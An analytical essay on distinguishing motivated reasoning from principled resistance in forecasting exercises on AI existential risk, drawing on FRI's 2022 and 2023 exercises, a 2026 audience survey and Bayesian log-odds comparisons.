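# Detecting motivated reasoning in structured disagreements about AI risk

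## What the diagnosis has to tell apart

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict uncertain events, has run exercises in which some of them debate the question for weeks or months and record their probabilities as they go. They mostly finish with about the same probabilities they started with. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" after the first exercise, and a smaller one in 2023 had much the same result.

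Participants in the 2023 exercise could generally summarise the other side's arguments well, which makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation for their disagreement. In their report on the exercise, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues left open how much of the disagreement came from explicit arguments, how much from worldviews that people struggle to put into words, and how much from "potentially non-epistemic factors", meaning influences unrelated to what is true. Finding out whether such influences were at work requires distinguishing two explanations that look alike to an observer. The participants may have been protecting a conclusion they wanted, or they may have been applying a standard of evidence that the other side's arguments did not meet.

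A participant's risk estimate is the probability they give to an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI calls participants with high estimates the concerned group and those with low estimates the skeptical group. Both explanations could apply to either group.

### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is processing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach, whatever the reason for wanting it. Much of the modern vocabulary comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of experiments in social psychology. Kunda distinguished an accuracy motive, the wish to be right whatever the conclusion, from a directional motive, the wish to reach a particular conclusion. She argued that both work by influencing which memories, rules and strategies people use on a problem. People who want to be accurate use the ones they think most appropriate, while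 people with a directional motive use the ones they think most likely to lead to the conclusion they want.

Kunda used "motivated reasoning" for reasoning driven by either a wish to be accurate or a directional motive, meaning a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Current usage is narrower. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, keep the term for cases where the directional motive is strong and outweighs the wish to be accurate, and the diagnosis needs this sense. They also treat the two motives as separate quantities rather than opposite ends of one scale, so a person can badly want both to be right and to reach a certain answer. Somebody who spends eight weeks on a forecasting project almost certainly cares about accuracy, but that does not rule out a directional motive.

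Kunda argued that wanting a conclusion isn't enough to make people believe it. They also need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, so they search their memory for one, without noticing that the search is one-sided. For example, someone who wants to believe they will succeed academically recalls more of their past successes than their failures. They also have knowledge that would support the opposite conclusion, but they don't search for it. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from earlier psychologists. A motivated participant will therefore have reasons, perhaps good ones, and will sincerely report that those reasons led them to their conclusion. Reading participants' written rationales, or asking them, won't reveal much about whether their reasoning was motivated.

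Two invented cases show what the pattern might look like in a debate about AI. A forecaster with a low estimate of the risk, who has spent years publicly arguing that technology scares are overblown, checks every step of a paper that predicts catastrophe but accepts without scrutiny an equally loosely argued essay on why AI will remain a tool. A safety researcher with a high estimate, whose job and friendships depend on the danger being real, criticizes the essay in detail and accepts the paper without checking it.

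Bad reasoning alone doesn't establish a directional motive. In one experiment that Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgements tried harder to be accurate, but this effort made their predictions worse because they were more likely than others to moderate them in response to useless information.

### Principled resistance

Resistance to updating is principled when it comes from a general standard of evidence that the person would apply whichever conclusion it favoured. The 2023 exercise has possible examples on both sides. One skeptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Gus, listed the challenge to "risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence" among the best arguments for low risk. If Gus would be just as unmoved by a thought experiment in which AI turns out to be safe, then keeping a low estimate is principled.

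On the concerned side, a participant with the alias Wesley wrote that different reference classes (sets of past cases used to set a starting rate) give different starting probabilities, and that this should at least cast doubt on extremely confident ones. Someone who holds this standard won't lower a 25% estimate merely because no technology has yet wiped out humanity. But they should be equally sceptical of reference classes that suggest danger. For example, concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Someone who dismisses the reassuring comparison but relies on the alarming one needs to explain why the second is better, and may well be able to.

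The test is whether people apply the same standard when it counts against their own view. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the concerned group as more willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader objected in the comments that this counts as a difference in worldview only if the concerned participants would reason that way about most questions. If they do it only for AI risk, it might be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. The same question applies to the skeptics' distrust of such arguments, and FRI listed as an open question whether the difference between the groups would persist in other debates.

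Plenty of disagreement needs neither explanation. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used a set of language models to map the reasoning in public debates about AI. It traces the split between optimists and pessimists on existential risk mainly to different views of causal mechanisms and different forecasts about whether people will be able to control what emerges. Two people with different pictures of how AI works can hear the same argument and honestly find it more or less convincing.

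### Bayes' rule in odds form

To compare how people respond to evidence one needs a way to state how much they *should* respond. Bayes' rule supplies it, and the version with odds is the easiest to use. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, p/(1−p), so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The prior is the probability a person holds before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the one they hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

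> posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

A participant who estimates the risk of catastrophe at 10% has prior odds of 1 to 9. If they then see evidence that is three times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a posterior probability of 25%.

A likelihood ratio below 1 lowers the estimate. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged, as it should, because the evidence supports both possibilities equally (University of Dundee, *Updating odds*).

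Strong evidence can still leave a small probability small. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the example of Marfan syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, with a prior of 1 in 15,000. A certain feature of the eye occurs in 70% of people who have the syndrome and 7% of people who don't, so the likelihood ratio is 10. Seeing the feature therefore raises the odds to only about 1 to 1,500. A doctor who sees it and still thinks the patient almost certainly doesn't have the syndrome has not ignored the evidence.

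Bayes' rule specifies how to use a likelihood ratio, but not how to arrive at one. Kahan's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, an essay on how to measure motivated reasoning in politics, distinguishes confirmation bias from motivated reasoning by how people arrive at the ratio. Someone who wants accurate beliefs should base it on valid criteria that don't depend on what they already think. In confirmation bias, people base it on how well the evidence fits their prior, while in motivated reasoning they base it on some goal other than accuracy, which in Kahan's work is loyalty to a political group.

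Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning are easy to confuse because a motive, over time, shapes the prior too. Kahan separates them by looking at new questions, on which people have no settled prior. Motivated reasoning still predicts that people will divide on these questions, while confirmation bias does not. Hutmacher and colleagues make the more general point that people usually believe what they want to be true, so either bias could explain why they respond skeptically to unwelcome evidence. They cite a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that tried to separate the two by asking people whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. Participants then judged the methods of a made-up study, with or without knowing its results. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to the bias. A diagnosis may well find a mixture of the two, and even with this design,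 one could argue that people hold the belief because of the wish.

A person whose resistance is principled assigns a likelihood ratio near 1 to a whole class of arguments, whether they are for high risk or low risk. Suppose two participants, one principled and one motivated, both start at 1%. They hear a long theoretical argument for catastrophe, give it a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and move to 1.1%. The two explanations for their resistance are observationally equivalent at this point, meaning that they predict exactly the same data, so we can't tell from the numbers which participant is motivated. Both then hear an equally long and theoretical argument that AI will be easy to control. The principled participant gives it a ratio of 1/1.1 and returns to 1%. The motivated one finds it rather convincing, gives it 1/3, and drops to about 0.4%. This difference distinguishes them only on the assumption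 that the two arguments were equally good, which is hard to arrange.

### Why log-odds

Risk estimates in this debate span several orders of magnitude. The 2023 exercise opened with a median of about 0.1% among the skeptics and 25% among the concerned, and it makes a great difference how one measures movement between such numbers. Let a person at each starting point receive the same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 3, and update perfectly:

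| Prior | Posterior | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 50% | 25 | 1.10 |

The concerned person and the skeptic gave the same evidence the same weight, so it would be wrong to call either one more responsive. The concerned person looks about 125 times as responsive if we measure the changes in percentage points. The skeptic looks more responsive if we measure them as multiples, because the skeptic's estimate tripled while the concerned person's only doubled.

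Log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), remove the distortion because taking the logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. A likelihood ratio of 3 adds ln 3, or 1.10, to anyone's log-odds, wherever they start. The skeptic goes from −6.91 to −5.81 and the concerned person from −1.10 to 0. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends the scale mainly because it makes the strength of evidence easier to grasp.

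The two people are also far apart on this scale. Getting from 0.1% to 25% takes a total likelihood ratio of 333, equivalent to five or six independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 3 each. A skeptic could fully accept several decent arguments and still be far below the concerned group.

The log-odds scale can exaggerate changes of mind at very low probabilities. The lowest opening estimate in the 2023 exercise was 0.0000001%. Someone who goes from there to 0.0001% has moved by 6.9 in log-odds, more than the distance between the group medians, but may have meant "practically zero" both times.

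### The exercises and the usual diagnostics

In a structured disagreement exercise, the organisers recruit people who disagree and ask each of them for a probability on the same precisely worded question. The participants then exchange arguments under set rules, usually with a moderator, and give their probabilities again, often several times. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the first such exercise run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), in which forecasters went through four stages and had incentives both to predict accurately and to write reasons that improved other people's predictions. The 2023 exercise was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents are asked to describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. Every two weeks, participants met someone from the other group on a video call,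 summarised that person's position, and worked with them to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their risk estimates.

Three diagnostics recur when people try to detect motivated reasoning in such a setting:

- Measuring asymmetric updating means comparing how far a participant moves after arguments for high risk with how far they move after equally strong arguments for low risk.
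- Argument ratings ask participants to score the other side's strongest arguments, on the suspicion that someone who finds all of them worthless is defending a conclusion.
- An ideological Turing test checks whether a participant can state the opposing view so that its holders take the statement for one of their own.

People who apply consistent standards can still do badly on these measures, because the two sides use different kinds of argument. Another commenter on FRI's summary suggested that the concerned group relies on theory with many steps because it has to explain why the future will depart from the historical record, while skeptics can point to the record. If so, a participant who distrusts long theoretical arguments on *every* subject will respond more to the case for low risk than to the case for high risk, and will look biased even without preferring either conclusion. A participant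 who distrusts historical analogies for new technologies will look biased in the other direction.

### Why it matters to the people who use the estimates

An official or a funder may have to get one working number out of two estimates, 0.1% and 25%. A plain average gives about 12.6%, while averaging the log-odds gives 1.8%. Setting one person aside as biased leaves either 0.1% or 25%, so the choice of whom to discount can change the answer by a factor of 250.

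People already make that decision informally. One commenter on FRI's summary argued that the concerned group's judgement might be biased because its members would be among the most important people in history if they were right. By contrast, the commenter argued, the superforecasters in the skeptical group (people with excellent records on short-range questions) had little to lose by raising their estimates. A participant in the exercise replied that FRI had selected those superforecasters because they gave low probabilities. Both remarks are reasonable, but neither is based on measuring how either group handled evidence.

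If an estimate comes from motivated reasoning, its holder has seen evidence that the number does not properly reflect. Someone using the estimate then has grounds to give it less weight, or to adjust it towards the neglected evidence if they can tell how much was neglected. A principled estimate does reflect the evidence, weighed by a rule that the holder can state and would apply elsewhere. A user who disagrees with the rule can argue against it or recalculate with a different one, but discounting the estimate for bias would discard an honest judgement. The diagnosis doesn't show which estimate is correct, since a motivated reasoner can be right by luck and a rule can be wrong even when it is applied consistently.

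## What AI risk exercises have recorded so far

### The 2022 tournament

FRI held its first exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Participants forecast several threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

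As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every extinction risk in the tournament, but the difference was much larger for AI. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from a general readiness or reluctance to expect disaster. That wouldn't explain why the groups differed so much more over AI than over nuclear war.

The two groups often agreed about the near future of AI. For example, the experts expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, a small difference compared with their disagreement over extinction. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025, five years before the experts' date and ten years before the superforecasters'. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, a follow-up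 in September 2025 found that both groups had greatly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that then occurred. These results give little reason to trust one group over the other about 2100, because the Olympiad is a single question and the 9.7% figure covers only the superforecasters.

Readers of the tournament's results suggested that the participants had not engaged enough. Damien Laird observed in a post-mortem that comments and chat messages dwindled as the tournament went on. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. FRI designed its 2023 collaboration partly to test objections like these.

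### Who took part in 2023, and what they did

FRI recruited eleven people for each group. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the 2022 tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had impressed FRI's staff or other participants with their reasoning. For the concerned group, FRI wanted people it expected to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. It first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, for names. It then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Several of the people it found had good public forecasting records.

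The project ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. FRI asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. Most of the debate took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when an exchange turned combative. They also moderated about 35 one-hour video calls between skeptics and concerned participants.

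FRI defined an existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a period of at least a million years in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. This definition excludes a future in which AI takes control but leaves a large human population and economy in place, however bad that future is.

### How the estimates moved

| Group | | Start | End |
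|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | Median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| | Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| | Range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Median | 25% | 20% |
| | Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| | Range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, nearly all of it because the concerned group's median fell. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so whether they moved towards the concerned group depends on the choice of average.

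Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, none raised them, and five ended where they began. Among the eleven skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one raised an estimate only to correct a typo. The skeptics' nine real changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

Views also varied widely within the groups. At the start, the most worried skeptic was at 3% and the least worried concerned participant at 4%. By the end, these figures were 2% and 2.4%. That skeptic was far closer to a member of the other group than to the skeptic at 0.0001%. Diagnosing either group as a whole would mean giving one verdict on people who hold very different views, possibly for different reasons.

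How much the two groups disagree depends partly on the outcome and the date. Asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median skeptic gave a probability of 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. That gap is still large, but much smaller as a ratio. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned.

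The two groups also gave similar probabilities for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a steep fall in human well-being. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the following centuries. When FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

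That 30% is evidence against the suspicion that the skeptics are clinging to a comforting belief that AI is harmless. Several of them also called their own estimates for this century worryingly high, and one, Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But someone who wants to feel safe may find it easier to accept that a disaster could happen in the year 2600 than in their own lifetime.

### The reasons participants gave

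Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited policy responses to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a shift in public attitudes had made a slowdown of AI research more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18%, having left regulation out of the original model, and now thought that at least the EU and the US would adopt some that helped.

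A fourth participant cited a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans arose. A fifth moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover less severe than that, and the sixth gave no reason.

Of these, only the point about other species looks like a response to the kind of argument the groups were exchanging, and that participant may have reached it through private reading instead. The fifth participant reclassified a bad outcome and may not have become less worried. The fall in the concerned group's median from 25% to 20% is therefore weak evidence that the skeptics persuaded anyone.

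The policy updates are weak evidence against a directional motive. Three people accepted news that someone determined to keep a high estimate could have dismissed. But the news was also welcome to anyone who had spent years asking governments to take AI seriously, and they could accept it without conceding that the skeptics had been right about anything. Their response to it doesn't show how they would treat an argument that they had been wrong all along.

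The concerned participants' stated reasons also fit poorly with other things they reported. In the survey at the end of the project, none of them named policy responses as their main disagreement with the skeptics. They had also often forecast that particular policies would change their estimates little, which Rosenberg and colleagues think is inconsistent with what some of them then did. Perhaps a broad change in public mood affected their estimates more than any single policy would. They may also have been poor at predicting what would change their estimates, in which case their accounts of what did change them deserve some caution too.

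At least one skeptic drew a similar conclusion from the same events. Kim wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made them think governments were more likely to regulate AI. Kim saw this as part of the case for low risk.

Small or ambiguous changes in belief also occur in disagreements outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations in their own fields. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. Some in the last group thought that each theory had "evolved a bit", or that they now knew when each side's intuition held. A probability recorded at the start and the end would miss most of these changes. Respondents who reported no shift cited strong evidence for their original hypothesis, as a participant would whether their reasoning was principled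 or motivated.

### What the 2023 design leaves mixed together

FRI chose its participants because they disagreed strongly. That suits a search for cruxes, but it leaves out people in the middle, who might have changed their estimates more. The skeptics had also taken part in the 2022 tournament and given a probability below 1% there. Because they had already met the arguments and stayed unconvinced, they are a poor sample for measuring how readily skeptics in general change their minds. For the concerned group, FRI looked for people who could present their side's views clearly, which may favour practised advocates. A difference in how the two groups handle evidence could therefore come from the way FRI recruited them.

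The groups did not receive the same evidence either. FRI asked the skeptics to prepare by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. FRI did not arrange similar preparation for the concerned group on the case for low risk.

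The skeptics' steadiness is more striking if the material was new to them, because material that repeated what they had heard in 2022 should have moved them very little. FRI assigned the reading as preparation, so their opening estimates may already include some of its effect. The difference in hours also makes the result harder to interpret, although the skeptics spent much of their extra time on their own forecasts and rationales, so 80 hours of work does not mean 80 hours of exposure to the other side.

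The project began just after GPT-4 came out, as regulators and the public were starting to react. In May, hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed a statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All 22 participants were following the news while they debated. A comparison group that recorded estimates on the same dates without debating would have shown how much the news alone changed people's estimates. Without one, the only way to separate the effects of the debate from those of the news is to rely on the participants' own accounts.

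With eleven people in each group, one or two changes of mind can also change the results. Others can at least rework the analysis, because the Forecasting Research Institute's online repository, *adversarial-collab*, includes the code and the participants' conditional forecasts under aliases.

### A public event in 2026

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, took a much quicker measurement on a very different group. They surveyed the audience before and after a book event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments that Kestin had gathered beforehand. One was that language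 models might be easier to align with human goals because they learn from human data. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both completed surveys for 89 of them. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, assuming that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The broader outcome and the assumption should both make these estimates higher than answers to FRI's question, so the levels aren't comparable. Respondents chose among seven bands, such as 20–40% and 40–60%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints.

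The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same band. The changes varied with how much respondents had heard or read about the subject before:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Same band | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
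| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One further respondent had heard nothing before. The correlation between familiarity and the size of the change was −0.38. Familiarity did not significantly predict people's views before the event, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers moved more. The apparent reversal among the experts comes from two people, and Kestin and Soares treat it as tentative.

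This pattern bears on the 2023 result because the participants in that project mostly knew the subject well. An argument that someone has already taken into account shouldn't move them again, since its likelihood ratio the second time is 1. Some of the lack of movement in 2023 could therefore come from people already knowing the arguments, which requires neither a motive nor a special standard of evidence. But people who have known a debate for years have also had longer to become attached to a side, and people who are attached wouldn't change their minds either. Distinguishing these explanations would require arguments that are new even to experts.

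The measurement also has problems. The bands are wide, so a respondent who went from 58% to 42% would count as unchanged. The researchers asked about prior familiarity only in the second survey, when respondents impressed by the talk might have rated their earlier knowledge lower. The audience chose to attend an event with an alarming title, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to give higher numbers afterwards, even anonymously.

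They also found that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign of genuine belief updating. This is weak evidence, because a one-sided but persuasive talk would also raise confidence, and confidence rose most among people with little prior familiarity, who had just spent about an hour on the subject.

### What the researchers say about motives

Rosenberg and colleagues examined four explanations for the disagreement in their project: too little engagement or understanding, different expectations about AI up to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and worldviews that differ on more than AI. They did not test motivated reasoning, but they raised it when discussing the implications of their results, citing Kunda's review among other work.

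They come closest to discussing motivated reasoning when they ask why the groups trust different kinds of evidence. Their list of possible reasons includes social incentives, knowledge of AI, professional training and personality. They observed that the skeptics tended to spend longer on each question, met deadlines more often and were highly communicative by email, which might mean that they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. Traits like these could affect how somebody weighs an argument without making them want either conclusion to be true, so even a confirmed difference in personality would not establish motivated reasoning.

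Kestin and Soares mention a possible bias on the other side. When they discuss why AI researchers in an earlier survey gave much lower estimates than their audience, they suggest that people who choose a career in AI could also tend to give low estimates of its dangers. Their own survey can't be used to check this, because it recorded people's occupations and familiarity with the subject but not which answer they hoped was true.

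## Writing down the suspected motives and the innocent explanations

Asking participants which answer they hope is true would help, but it wouldn't establish which estimate they are motivated to give. Someone can dread a catastrophe and still have reasons to want a high estimate. Before looking at any data, an investigator therefore needs to write down which motives each group might have, what else could explain the same behaviour, and what each explanation predicts. Otherwise, it is too easy to find a motive afterwards for whatever a participant does. An investigator could attribute a concerned participant's lower estimate to a wish for relief, or a higher one to a wish for vindication.

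### Motives on both sides

The usual suspects are comfort, career, funding, reputation and group loyalty. All of them could push an estimate either way:

| Motive | How it could raise an estimate | How it could lower one |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | An anxious person wants their fear to make sense | A parent wants to believe their children will be safe |
| Career | A safety researcher's job depends on the danger being real | An engineer who builds AI wants the work to be harmless |
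| Funding | A grantee's funder takes the risk seriously | A grantee's funder profits from AI |
| Reputation | Someone who has warned the public wants to be proved right | A forecaster known for calm judgement fears looking credulous |
| Group loyalty | Friends and colleagues are worried | Friends and colleagues think the worry is a fad |

Several of these motives can act on the same person. A safety researcher who fears catastrophe doesn't want it to happen, which favours a low estimate. The same researcher may have spent ten years warning about it and would find it painful to have been wrong, which favours a high one. An outsider can't tell which wish is stronger. Even the wish to have been right can favour a lower estimate, as with the policy news that three concerned participants cited in 2023.

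Listing "reputation" as a suspected motive is too vague to predict anything. A usable entry names the people, the conclusion they want and the evidence they should find unwelcome. For example, one testable prediction is that forecasters who have published a low estimate under their own names should respond less to alarming evidence than equally skeptical forecasters who have not.

The 2023 exercise allows a rough check of one such entry. If hourly pay from Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about AI risk, were enough to raise people's estimates, the skeptics' median should have risen noticeably, but it barely moved. This is weak evidence against a funding motive among the skeptics, though we can infer little from it about people whose whole career depends on such a funder.

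Whoever writes the list will probably see the other side's motives more easily than their own. Yim, in *The Puzzle of Motivated Reasoning*, describes how this happens when someone disagrees with an equally well-informed person, looks inward, finds no bias, and concludes that the other person must be biased. But a biased person may also find no bias, as Kunda's "illusion of objectivity" implies. It seems sensible to have one person from each camp draft the motives for both.

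### Innocent explanations and their predictions

Yim also considers two groups who draw opposite conclusions about climate change from the same information. They may have different epistemic standards (habits of gathering evidence and drawing inferences), or one group may be engaging in motivated reasoning. Yim thinks both hypotheses seem to fit equally well, and that anyone who chooses motivated reasoning assumes the information allows only one rational response. That is hard to show for the probability of a catastrophe by 2100. "Different standards" is also too vague to test, so the investigator has to divide it into explanations that make predictions.

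The simplest innocent explanation is that the groups have different priors. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. They also thought extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time: someone has to build a superintelligent AI, it has to acquire goals that lead it to kill people, humans have to lose control of it, and it has to succeed in killing everybody, which they considered very hard. The concerned group argued that *survival* requires many things to go right. Yael, a member of that group, summed up the skeptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive" (it requires several things all to happen) and the concerned group's as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive".

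Suppose there are six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The risk of extinction is 26% if extinction requires all six, but 74% if survival does, because survival then has only a 26% chance. A skeptic who thinks extinction requires six steps and gives each a 30% chance arrives at 0.07%. People can disagree this much without anyone having rejected any evidence. If different priors fully explain the disagreement, both sides should assign about the same likelihood ratio to new evidence, and their log-odds should move in the same direction by about the same amount.

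Differences in trust could also keep people disagreeing. FRI asked participants to suppose that, by 2030, at least three of five well-known alignment researchers (people who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) would say their own risk estimates had halved. Of the nine skeptics who answered, seven said this would not change their estimate at all, and two said they would be less worried. The median concerned participant would have lowered their estimate from 25% to 6%. Gus, one of the skeptics, explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views wasn't clearly a reason to follow them: "It would in reality depend on why they are changing their mind".

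Both groups expected to learn most from their own peers. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median skeptic would raise their own estimate to 1%. Neither group put much trust in the other's peers, but the skeptics put in slightly less. FRI scored each question as a percentage of the most informative question possible. The question about superforecasters scored 0.43% for the median concerned participant, while the question about alignment researchers scored zero for the median skeptic.

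The imagined news, that leading opponents had halved their estimates, supported the skeptics' own view. Seven out of nine ignoring it looks like a sign of closed minds, but a skeptic who wanted to protect a low number should have welcomed it. I would expect someone to ignore it if they distrust these researchers whichever way they move, though a person already at 0.1% loses little by ignoring good news. FRI did not ask what the skeptics would do if the same researchers *doubled* their estimates, which would have been a useful comparison.

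Participants also said they would follow their own peers towards the other side's view. This counts against a strong attachment to the conclusion, but not against group loyalty, because someone who wants to agree with their friends would follow them too. Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish informational influence, where people infer that trusted peers have learned something, from normative influence, where people defer to their group. They think informational influence is more likely, but leave it to future work to separate the two. One way would be to vary the reasons the peers give. Someone who relies on their peers for information should move less if the reasons are poor, while someone who follows out of loyalty should move anyway.

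Participants may also know the arguments already, as many people at the Harvard event did. If so, they should respond little to familiar arguments from *either* side and normally to new ones. They should also be able to list the arguments they know, so an investigator can ask for the list at the start and compare it with the arguments that come up later. A participant who says "I've already counted that" only after hearing an awkward argument is harder to believe.

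Finally, people may discount a whole type of argument. Stella, a concerned participant, put the skeptics' objection well: arguments for AI risk rely on many steps and vague concepts such as "intelligence", without direct evidence, and arguments of that kind are often wrong. One could in principle check how often such arguments have been wrong. The concerned group, in turn, discounted base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. Pascal thought they would not be very helpful if AI made the economy grow by 15% a year. No such technology has existed before, so past frequencies may be a poor guide to what it would do.

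Someone who discounts a type of argument in general should respond weakly to it whichever conclusion it favours, and normally to other evidence. The skeptics' answers fit this fairly well. FRI asked about a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. Both groups gave this a 5% chance of happening by 2030. It would have taken the median concerned participant down to 2%, but the median skeptic would not have moved, even though the theory was reassuring. By contrast, the median skeptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. However, experts chosen by the concerned group would have judged the alignment solution, so the skeptics may have distrusted the judges instead of the theory. It would take a separate test to show whether people apply such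 a discount evenly in practice.

### Different pictures of how AI works

People may also disagree about what causes what, which *Why They Disagree* identifies as a main source of the dispute over existential risk. Its revised version of September 2026 covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show with many guests who work in AI. Two language models extracted the premises behind each guest's conclusions, and a third combined their work. The researchers then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and used the models to search for claims that could not both be true. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were resolved.

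| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often the type occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative (what is desirable) | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Current facts and values caused less disagreement than their share of the arguments would suggest. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Optimists tended to think people can control AI's behaviour because they design it, while pessimists thought its capabilities and failures emerge in ways nobody can fully foresee.

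If this is the reason for the disagreement, two participants should converge when they assume the same answer to the causal question, even if they dislike what follows from it. The podcast analysis does not test that. The researchers analyse only the reasoning that speakers express, and make no claim about why they argue as they do. Forecasts and causal claims are hard to check, so wishes can easily influence them. A motivated speaker would probably dispute the same kinds of premise as a sincere speaker with a different model.

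The analysis only slightly supports the skeptics' complaint about long arguments. Across all the AI topics on the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. Within a topic, the two sides used a similar mix of premise types.

### Is it reasonable to remain unmoved?

The innocent explanations so far describe why somebody might not change their mind, but not whether they should, which is a question for philosophers. The best-known treatment of that question, Thomas Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), starts from an experiment in which psychologists showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same mixed set of studies on whether it deters murder. The two groups moved further apart, and Kelly asks whether people who respond to evidence this way are being unreasonable.

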